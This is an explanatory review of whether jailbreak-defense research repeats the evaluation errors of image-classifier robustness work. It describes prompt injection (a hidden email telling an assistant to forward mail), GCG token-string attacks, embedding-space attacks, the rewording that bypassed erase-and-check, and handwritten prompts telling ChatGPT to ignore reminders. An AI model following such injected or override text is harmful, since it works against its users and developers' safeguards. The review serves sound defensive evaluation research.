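# Does research on jailbreak defenses repeat the evaluation errors of image-classifier robustness research?

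## Jailbreaks, defenses and adaptive tests

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce text their developers don't want, such as instructions for making a weapon, so developers train them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce the forbidden content anyway, and a defense is any added measure meant to stop such attacks. A paper that proposes a defense usually reports the attack success rate, which is how often attacks still succeeded with the defense in place. This rate is often close to zero.

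An attack success rate close to zero can mean that the defense is strong or that the attacks in the test were weak. For years in research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, the usual explanation turned out to be weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language-model research is repeating this mistake. They attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had reported rates near zero, and raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them. This matters in practice because several AI developers have promised in their safety frameworks to prevent serious misuse of their most capable models, which probably requires defenses that hold against people who are trying to get around them.

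### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the evidence on this question concerns prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads to make it work against its user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST.

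*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) remarks that people often conflate jailbreaks with prompt injections. Vassilev and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to any attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a more trusted party's prompt, so on their definition a user can commit one directly. They call an injection hidden in data the model processes "indirect", which is roughly what Nasr and colleagues mean by plain "prompt injection". *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, notes that a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by its mechanism. Some attacks are both, but getting a customer-support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because the developer didn't train the bot to refuse that. A role-play plea sent to a model with no operator instructions to override can only be a jailbreak.

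Nasr and colleagues tested ten of their twelve defenses with prompt injections and only two with jailbreaks. Their lessons about how to test apply fairly well to jailbreaks, since both kinds of attacker search for text that makes a model misbehave. Their success rates apply less well, because a tester can check whether an assistant forwarded an email but has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some injection defenses also rely on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, which is not possible in a jailbreak because the attacker writes the whole message.

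### Four families of defense

Prompting defenses add text to what the model reads and leave the model unchanged. The simplest is a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Another, prompt sandwiching, targets injections by repeating the user's request after the untrusted document, to keep the model on the user's task.

Training defenses change the model. A developer might collect jailbreaks that have worked and train the model further until it refuses them, hoping it will also refuse attacks outside the collection.

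Input rewriting changes the prompt before the model receives it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an honest request but disrupts an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

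Filters inspect the input or the output and block what looks dangerous. One that Jain and colleagues tried measures perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of *n* tokens the filter computes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. The filter blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. The filter caught nearly all the machine-made attack strings in their test, which were mostly gibberish. It also flagged between 6 and 9 percent of harmless instructions on average, depending on the version.

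Evaluations should report this burden on honest users alongside any attack success rate, since a model that refuses every request is useless even though its attack success rate is zero. Commercial products often use layered safeguards, such as a trained model, filters, monitoring and account bans, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the forbidden result. Researchers have to make several decisions before they can compute it.

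Researchers must decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. Early papers searched the model's answer for stock phrases, a crude proxy for harm. Most papers now use a judge, which is a language model or classifier that decides whether the answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, that judges fall short of human judgment and that many setups still count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

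Researchers must also decide what counts as a case. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports one success rate averaged over all its attack strings and another that counts an attack as successful if at least one string works. The second rate is always at least as high, and it is closer to what matters to an attacker, who needs only one success.

Reported rates also depend on the stage at which successes are counted. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a defense that checks prompts before they reach the model. Of 1,440 stored jailbreak prompts, 6.9 percent got past the input check and 4.9 percent also jailbroke the model. Only the 4.9 percent figure is an ASR in the sense used above.

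The source of the attacks is the test decision that matters most for this question. The source that takes the least effort is a fixed attack set: prompts that someone wrote or computed before the defense existed, which testers reuse unchanged. Fixed sets make it easy to repeat a test and compare defenses. According to *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Devina Jain, Hartmann and Li, most safety benchmarks for language-model agents rely on attack pools collected before the evaluation.

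A generic automated attack is a published search algorithm that testers run unchanged. The usual choice is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a request. Jain and colleagues put its budget at 513,000 model evaluations and its computation at five to six orders of magnitude above that of attacks on image classifiers. Unlike a stored list of prompts, such an algorithm can produce new prompts for the system under test, but it does not take the defense into account. For example, GCG run unchanged against a perplexity filter keeps producing the gibberish that the filter catches. The attack can also fail because the defense has made its search signal useless without removing the underlying weakness, which researchers call gradient masking.

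An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested. An adaptive attacker facing the perplexity filter would look for attacks that read as fluent prose.

Attacks can be adapted to a defense to different degrees. A second experiment in *GuardrailAgent* adapted its attack to only one component of the defense, which compares each incoming prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. A language model replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled anything in the library. Only 1.4 percent of the prompts then succeeded, fewer than before the rewriting. The paper suggests that the rewriting may have removed what made the prompts effective. This is plausible because the procedure stopped once the resemblance was low enough, whether or not the prompt still worked as a jailbreak. Searching for prompts that succeed against the whole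 system would be a harder test.

### What the attacker knows

A full description of a test includes a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. White-box access, one of the three usual labels, means the attacker sees the whole system, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. A tester with the weights can also run an embedding-space attack, which leaves the wording unchanged and alters the model's continuous internal representation of it. Someone with only a chat window cannot do this.

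A black-box attacker sees only the system's answers. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but papers define it differently. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) uses the term for an attacker who cannot compute gradients but can obtain the probabilities that the model gives to particular next tokens. Nasr and colleagues call nearly the same situation black-box. Jain and colleagues use grey-box to mean that the attacker cannot access key parts of the system, such as the model's weights and the filters.

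An attacker with less access to the system relies more on trial and error, so the query budget (the number of times the attacker may try an input) becomes important.

An attacker's level of access is separate from whether the attack is adapted to the defense, although NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of the defenses. A tester with full access to the weights can run GCG unmodified, which makes the test white-box but not adaptive. Black-box tests can be adaptive too, since someone with only a chat window can notice which phrasings a filter rejects and work around them. A paper that reports a "white-box evaluation" therefore doesn't establish whether anyone tried to beat the specific defense.

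### An invented example

Suppose a team tests a new filter on 100 jailbreak prompts from earlier papers and online forums, each of which got forbidden content out of a model that had no filter. The filter stops 98 of them and the other two succeed, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 2 percent.

The 100 prompts are on the list because they worked against a system without the filter. The filter did not exist when they were written, so their writers had no reason to avoid what it detects. The 2 percent therefore measures only how often prompts written without knowledge of the filter get past it.

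An attacker who knows about the filter would start with the two jailbreaks that got past it. These may be general templates that fit almost any request, in which case the attacker could use them for everything and might succeed nearly every time. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that single attack strings can work across many different requests. But the two may also be flukes that work only for one odd topic, and the filter may detect a feature that every jailbreak needs. Then 2 percent would be about right even for an informed attacker, but testing on the stored list gives 2 percent in both cases.

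Adding more prompts of the same kind does not help much. With 100 prompts, the statistical uncertainty runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. Ten thousand prompts would narrow that range greatly, but the estimate would apply only to prompts from the same source.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If every new prompt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success in 35 attempts, and an 87 percent chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the query budget.

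The 2 percent figure is fair evidence that the filter stops people who copy known jailbreaks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues, who are harsh critics of filters in general, grant that blocking unsophisticated attackers has practical value. But it is a mistake to treat the figure as a measure of what a determined attacker could do.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how serious this mistake is in the jailbreak literature and how testers should respond. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argue that the errors of image-classifier research are recurring and that every defense should face well-resourced attackers who adapt to it. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that text and deployment call for a different standard. Because searching over text takes so much computation and attackers can see so little of real products, they thought a realistic test should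 cap the attacker's computation and treat white-box robustness as an aspiration. Rando and colleagues, a team of four that includes Carlini and Tramèr from the Nasr paper, come closest to a third view. On this view, the old standard of strong adaptive testing is right, but researchers cannot yet meet it because harm has no formal definition, attacks have no natural bounds, and no automated search reliably finds the worst case.

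## How image-classifier defenses came to be overrated

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier put it in the wrong category. Researchers need to limit the alteration, since an attacker who could change everything would simply swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Most of them use a bounded-perturbation threat model, in which the attacker adds a change *d* to an image *x* and the size of *d* may not exceed a limit *ε*. The attacker tries to solve

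$$\max_{d}\; L(f(x+d),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

where *f* is the classifier, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The norm ‖*d*‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With the most common choice, *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit is 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range, for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories.

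In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this threat model represents real attackers poorly. They defend it because it is precisely defined and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Papers on image defenses usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when all of them are under attack. A higher robust accuracy means a stronger defense, the reverse of the attack success rate used for jailbreak defenses. Finding the strongest possible attack on each image is usually intractable, so testers run a search and report the accuracy against the attacks it finds. This figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better search might fool the classifier on more images.

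### Why the search is cheap

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors). An attacker who can only try inputs might have to nudge each number separately to learn which changes raise the loss. With the network's weights, the attacker can instead compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each number, using one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

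The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the following step:

$$d_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(d_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_d L(f(x+d_k),y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step of the attack moves every pixel value a small distance *α* in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any change larger than *ε*. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks of this kind generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Black-box attacks can easily need more than 100,000 queries.

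PGD only works if the gradient is usable, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how easily the gradient can disappear. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If *p* is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to move in. A designer can cause this by multiplying the classifier's internal scores by a large constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions.

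One published CIFAR-10 model is an example of gradient masking. It classified 81.3 percent of unaltered images correctly. An attack that used the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7 percent, but a combination of different attacks reduced it to 40.2 percent.

### Four re-evaluations

Many attempts to classify adversarial images correctly had failed by 2017, so some researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose any. Several of the original tests had relied on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step.

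Carlini and Wagner first tried a stronger attack that made no effort to evade detection. Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than researchers had believed. One detector that had caught 99 percent of the simple attacks caught only 81 percent of the stronger ones and also rejected 28 percent of ordinary images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) tailored an attack to each of ten methods for detecting adversarial images, usually by writing a loss function that covered the classifier and the detector together. The attacks evaded all ten. Five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

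One of the ten detectors had looked good because of a quirk in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The pixels at the border of these images are almost always zero, and the usual attacks happened to change them slightly. The detector relied on those changes, which a new attack did not need to make.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. By then researchers routinely tested against iterative attacks such as PGD, but seven of the nine defenses relied, sometimes by accident, on spoiling the gradient that such attacks use. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

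The repairs were fairly simple. Some defenses process the image with a step that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. Because the step's output looks much like its input, the attacker can run it normally on the forward pass and treat it as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass. Other defenses add randomness, which makes each gradient noisy, so the attacker averages several of them. The paper proposing one such defense, which resized and padded images at random, reported 32.8 percent accuracy in its strongest test and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

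The seventh defense, which used a generative model to clean up each image, still classified 55 percent of the images correctly. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind it fails completely and that imperfections in the cleaning step hindered their attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper examines thirteen recent defenses, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. Because the attacks required no new techniques, they concluded that the problem was one of method. The defenses' developers acknowledged that the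 attacks worked in every case but one, where they did not reply.

Croce and Hein tried to reduce the need for skill in testing. Most papers, they observed, relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the classifier's scores cannot disturb
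- an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- an attack that uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models, with some adjustments for the randomness, and found lower accuracy than reported for all of them.

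The size of the overestimates varied a lot. For 36 of the 49 models, the published figure was off by 10 points or less, a moderate error. The worst case was a digit classifier whose robust accuracy fell from 64 percent to zero.

I don't think the record gives much reason to suspect that the pattern reflects one group's choice of targets, though Carlini is an author of three of these four studies.

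Croce and Hein independently reached a similar result with attacks that they did not tailor to each defense. The other studies did not select defenses for being weak either. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers, Athalye and colleagues took every paper of one kind from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses for variety and published the results for all of them.

The two studies from 2020 disagree about automation. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, while Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, almost always gave a better estimate of robustness than the original test. Both studies attacked k-winners-take-all, a defense that deliberately destroys the network's gradients. AutoAttack reduced one version's accuracy from 52.4 to 18.5 percent. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced a version with a claimed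 accuracy of 50 percent to 0.16 percent. The two versions may not be the same network, but the gap suggests that a good automated test can show that a defense is weak and still overestimate its accuracy under attack.

Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, also treats it as a minimum. In 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models and gave both the AutoAttack result and the best known result for each, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

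### Four errors

The failed tests in these studies involve four errors. None of them depends on the input being an image, so jailbreak papers can be checked for them too. The errors overlap, and a single test can contain several.

**The first error is testing a defense with reused or transferred attacks**, which were computed against some other model. One defense compressed each image before classifying it. It was tested on adversarial images made for the classifier without compression, and its reported accuracy was over 75 percent. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the compression step as well, and it succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. Attacks transferred from a similar network take little compute, but even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claimed robust accuracy below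 about 50 percent.

**The second error is using weak or badly tuned attacks.** The tester attacks the right system, but the search stops too early, uses bad settings or follows a masked gradient. One defense, which combined several deliberately diverse networks, had a reported accuracy of 48 percent under attack. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original code and tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy to 26 percent. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 reduced it to 20 percent, 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and three repetitions reduced it to 7 percent. A different kind of attack then reduced it to zero. That attack did not exist when the defense was published, but ordinary tuning had already removed most of the claimed robustness.

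**Error 3: attacks not adapted to the defense.** These attacks may be powerful, but they don't target the way the defense works. One defense trained a network to place each category's images near a fixed point, then assigned each image to the category with the nearest point. The original evaluation used standard attacks with the standard loss. In the re-test, rescaling the scores reduced accuracy only from 24 to 18 percent, but an attack that moved images directly toward the point of a wrong category reduced it to under 0.5 percent.

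Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later regretted not making this clear. They wrote that other researchers should not cite the 2017 paper to justify that threat model.

**The fourth error is to adapt the attack to the defense but miss its weak point.** One detector, for which its developers claimed a detection rate of 71 percent, added random noise to an image and measured how the classifier's scores shifted, on the assumption that adversarial images are unusually sensitive to noise. The developers did try an attack that produced noise-resistant images, but it rarely succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the detector also reacted to abnormally high confidence, which PGD produces because it pushes the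 loss as far as it can. They instead made each adversarial image produce scores like those of an ordinary image from another category, and averaged over the noise. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

Error 4 is the hardest for readers to spot because the paper does contain an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering what the new defense required. They suspect this is partly because attack papers usually describe only the attack that finally worked, not how it was found.

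Experts can make the same mistake. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that relied on randomly switching off parts of the network, it still caught 60 percent of the images from their first tailored attack. They found that their loss function was hard to optimize, replaced it, and reached 98 percent success. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported in good faith that the detector resisted an adaptive attack. Even so, they considered it the only one of the ten methods that was not completely broken, because it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though these were still invisible to people.

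### Sanity checks

A tester whose attack fails has to find out whether the defense is strong or the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues collected checks that help with this. Most of them rely on the fact that an attacker with more power should not do worse:

- Success should rise as the permitted change *ε* grows, and it should reach 100 percent when there is no limit.
- Attacks that take many steps should beat attacks that take one.
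- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, and random guessing should not find adversarial images that a gradient search missed.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the search had not finished.
- Adaptive attacks should beat all others.

Some of the papers whose defenses failed contained results that violate these checks. One paper, whose defense combined networks through an error-correcting code, reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at *ε* = 0.5. This is impossible against a competent attack, because a change of that size can turn any image solid gray, leaving the classifier to guess among ten categories. The paper cited the same curve as evidence that the defense did not mask the gradient, since accuracy fell as *ε* grew. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials in the code. After they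 removed these and made a few further improvements to the attack, accuracy at *ε* = 0.031 fell from the reported 57 percent to under 5 percent.

Another warning sign appeared in an ICLR 2018 paper on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. The defended model kept 80 percent accuracy under the paper's white-box attack, but only 67 percent on adversarial images made using a different model. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack was not working properly.

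Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list of checks mechanically. A useless defense could pass every check, and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not pass them all. The checks are best at exposing weak attacks and masked gradients. They are less useful for detecting an adaptive attack that misses the defense's weak point, because such an attack may behave normally while optimizing the wrong objective.

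### What held up

Adversarial training held up best among the defenses without a proof. Ordinary training looks for network weights *θ* that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+d),y)\Big].$$

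The developer runs PGD against the current network, trains the network to classify the resulting images correctly, and repeats. The attacks change as the network changes, so the network can't memorize a fixed set of images.

Athalye and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, one of the two defenses in their study that did not rely on spoiled gradients. It kept 47 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at *ε* = 0.031, and they could not invalidate its claims. AutoAttack later reduced the figure to 44 percent, a small drop compared with those of the broken defenses.

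This protection is still modest. The attacker succeeds on more than half of the images, and the network classifies only about 87 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for ordinary networks of the time. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others, and researchers had found the method difficult to apply to ImageNet. By 2020 the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's comparison, which used extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 59.5 percent.

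Adversarial training also depends on how strong the training attack is. The thermometer encoding defense included adversarial training, but it trained the network against a weak attack. Its reported accuracy was 80 percent. The re-test found 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

Careful testing produced accurate figures even for weak defenses. The other ICLR 2018 defense without spoiled gradients had a claimed accuracy of only 16 percent, at a smaller *ε*, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15 percent. The original evaluation had used a strong attack. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the one model whose reported accuracy did not fall had already been tested with an attack that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

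Developers of certified defenses prove, without relying on attacks, that no change within the limit can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image. These proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound, so together they can narrow the range in which the true value lies. For one digit classifier in Croce and Hein's study, the proven lower bound was 93.32 percent and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 percent, so no future attack within that threat model can reduce the figure by more than about two thirds of a point. The original attack-based test had given 96.38 percent.

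Certification was much less useful on harder problems. Carlini and colleagues note that it generally required a network designed for it, and that the best uncertified defenses often had far higher estimated robustness. In 2020, certified defenses still could not compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. A certificate also covers only the images already checked and the kind of change named in the proof, so it gives no guarantee for a new photograph or against an attacker who rotates the picture instead of adjusting its pixels.

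## The case that jailbreak research repeats these errors

A few months after GCG appeared, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, warned that language-model research was about to repeat the cycle seen in image research. They argued that image defenses had been overrated partly because researchers were slow to adopt good testing practices. New defenses for language models were already appearing within weeks of the attacks they were meant to stop, and researchers had not agreed on a benchmark or a threat model.

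Schwinn and colleagues wanted defense papers to state every limit on the attacker. Their list covers the system prompt, the parts of the input the attacker may change, the use of images or audio, the kind of output that counts as a success, the number of tokens the attacker may alter, and whether the attack works on words or embeddings. A defense tested under tighter limits is more likely to fail once someone relaxes them, so Schwinn and colleagues recommended keeping the limits as loose as is reasonable.

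They also showed that a very strong test was already available for open models. Their embedding-space attack took 8.8 steps on average to make a small Llama 2 chat model begin the desired harmful answer, and it succeeded every time. It was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time.

### A certified defense and its bypass

Schwinn and colleagues illustrated the danger of narrow limits with a defense that came out a month after GCG and included a mathematical proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced this defense, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They wanted a proof because they knew that stronger attacks had repeatedly broken image defenses that relied on testing alone. Erase-and-check defends against attacks such as GCG that add a string of tokens *α* to a harmful request *P*.

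The method first asks a safety filter whether the whole prompt is harmful. It then deletes the last token and asks again, deletes the last two tokens and asks again, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method blocks the prompt. As long as the added string has no more than *d* tokens, one of the versions is exactly the original request. A request that the filter recognizes on its own therefore can't hide behind an added string. For a set of harmful requests this gives

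$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{is-harmful}(P)\big]\quad\text{for all }|\alpha|\le d,$$

where each function equals 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it does not.

The bound holds however the attacker finds the string, so it can be calculated without running an attack, by measuring how often the filter flags plain harmful requests. Llama 2 flagged 92 percent of them, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged 100 percent. The Llama 2 version also let through 97 percent of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens. Other versions of the method cover strings in the middle of a prompt and tokens scattered through it, but allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with DistilBERT.

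The guarantee only covers requests that the filter recognizes as harmful, and an attacker doesn't have to write one. Schwinn and colleagues got past the filter in less than a day. They first tried removing the request, so that the attack string alone would have to produce the harmful answer, but this proved difficult. They then replaced the telltale words in a request with vague ones and used GCG's search to find a string that steered the model toward the original harmful answer. The model began that answer, and the filter flagged neither the reworded request nor the string.

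This is fairly weak evidence about how often the bypass would work. Schwinn and colleagues describe one successful case and say it is not a complete evaluation, partly because the defense's code was not yet public. They print only the opening of the model's answer, which shows that the model agreed to help but not whether its help was any good.

They also write that the bypass broke the defense's certified robustness claim, but that statement is too strong. The filter gives the reworded request a score of 0, so the inequality above still holds but provides no guarantee for that request. Elsewhere they more accurately call the bypass a "seemingly minor change in the threat model". Kumar and colleagues limit their guarantee to attacks within a threat model. The current version of their paper, which is later than the criticism, leaves changes to the harmful request itself for future work.

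But the threat model poorly described the people the defense was meant to stop. Someone who wants help with malware can phrase the request in any way that gets an answer. The 92 percent figure is a valid bound for a particular list of requests with strings added to them, but it is weak evidence of how many determined users the defense would stop. Certificates for image classifiers have a similar limit, though it matters more here because rewording a request is one of the first things a person would try.

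### The charge that testing is "strictly worse"

Two years later, Nasr and colleagues argued that the warning had come true. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026, they call the state of adaptive testing for language-model defenses "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. They say current evaluations reuse malicious prompts from earlier work, run generic automated attacks on a fairly small computing budget, or do both.

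They attribute this to the field's history. Gradient attacks on image classifiers took little compute and worked far better than anything a person could do by hand, so researchers expected automated attacks to work on language models too. But automated attacks on language models turned out to be slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune. Testers therefore used stored prompts and short runs of standard tools instead, while skilled people continued to find jailbreaks that the tools missed.

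Taken literally, "strictly worse" is hard to defend, because Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of image defenses with adaptive tests was already close to zero in 2017. A comparison with 2020, when nearly all image defenses had such tests, is fairer. In one sense, though, testing on stored prompts is weaker than even the crude image attacks of 2017. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, but it calculates a new input for each image, while reusing a stored jailbreak involves no search.

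### Tests on known prompts

The first error in the image literature was testing a defense with attacks made for some other system. Nasr and colleagues cite several papers as examples of this error in language-model research, beginning with *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023). Its defense, Self-Reminder, places each user message between two reminders that ChatGPT should be responsible and avoid harmful content.

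Xie and colleagues took 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website, Jailbreak Chat, and dropped two that needed manual editing. They kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20 percent of the time against ChatGPT without the reminder, and combined each with ten harmful instructions to get 580 test cases. Their average attack success rates were as follows:

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
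|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 5% |
| Llama 2 | 14% | 5% |
| Vicuna | 87% | 70% |

The improvement on ChatGPT is large, but because it was measured on a stored list of jailbreaks, it mainly shows how well the defense stops people who copy known ones.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the 19 percent depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Some of the hardest jailbreaks to stop asked the model not to remind the user that it was a responsible AI. Their writers probably wanted to suppress ordinary refusals, but the request also counters the defense. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues tried to extract email addresses from ChatGPT. One multi-step attack, which included a fake acknowledgment from the model, succeeded 93 percent of the time on one set of addresses without the reminder and 80 percent with it.

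An outside test gave a less favorable result. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), the reminder reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 from 51 to 36 percent. It was less effective against requests that a language model had reworded, although nobody had tuned the rewording to defeat the reminder. The two papers may have used different prompts, judges or model versions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

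Xie and colleagues considered attackers who know about their reminder defense. They wrote two attacks by hand that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's text, and found the reminder "generally robust" to both. Nasr and colleagues cite the paper as an example of testing on known prompts but don't mention these attacks. Two handwritten attacks are a weak test, but they make the paper a less clear example than Nasr and colleagues suggest.

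A clearer example is *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024), a short paper that proposes a defense called SelfDefend. It describes the defense as generic enough to stop "all existing jailbreak attacks" and bases this claim on manual analysis with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Defenses with this kind of support can remain baselines for years. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes a defense for diffusion language models and compares it with Self-Reminder. It keeps Self-Reminder's original wording, so the prompt tells models that are not ChatGPT to be "a responsible ChatGPT". It also compares its defense with RPO, which adds a fixed defensive string to each prompt and which Nasr and colleagues had already bypassed almost every time. Outperforming such baselines is weak evidence that a defense is strong.

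### Generic attacks run unchanged

Some papers do use attacks that come from a search. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed placing one or two examples of refused requests before the user's message. In their headline result, this reduced the success rate of the "transferable GCG" attack on Llama 2 from 21 percent to zero. In a transferable attack, the attacker computes a string once and reuses it on other requests or models, so the search normally takes place without the defense. The attack was also weak, since it failed on 79 percent of the requests when the model had no added protection.

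The theory in the paper points to a harder test. Wei and colleagues model a language model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of responding, with weights *λ* and 1 − *λ*. Examples of refusals shift the weight toward the safe one. To bring the risk within *ε* of its level under purely safe behavior, the model calls for

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

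examples, where *Δ* measures how clearly a harmful answer differs from a safe one. The number grows slowly as *ε* shrinks, which is why a couple of examples might be enough.

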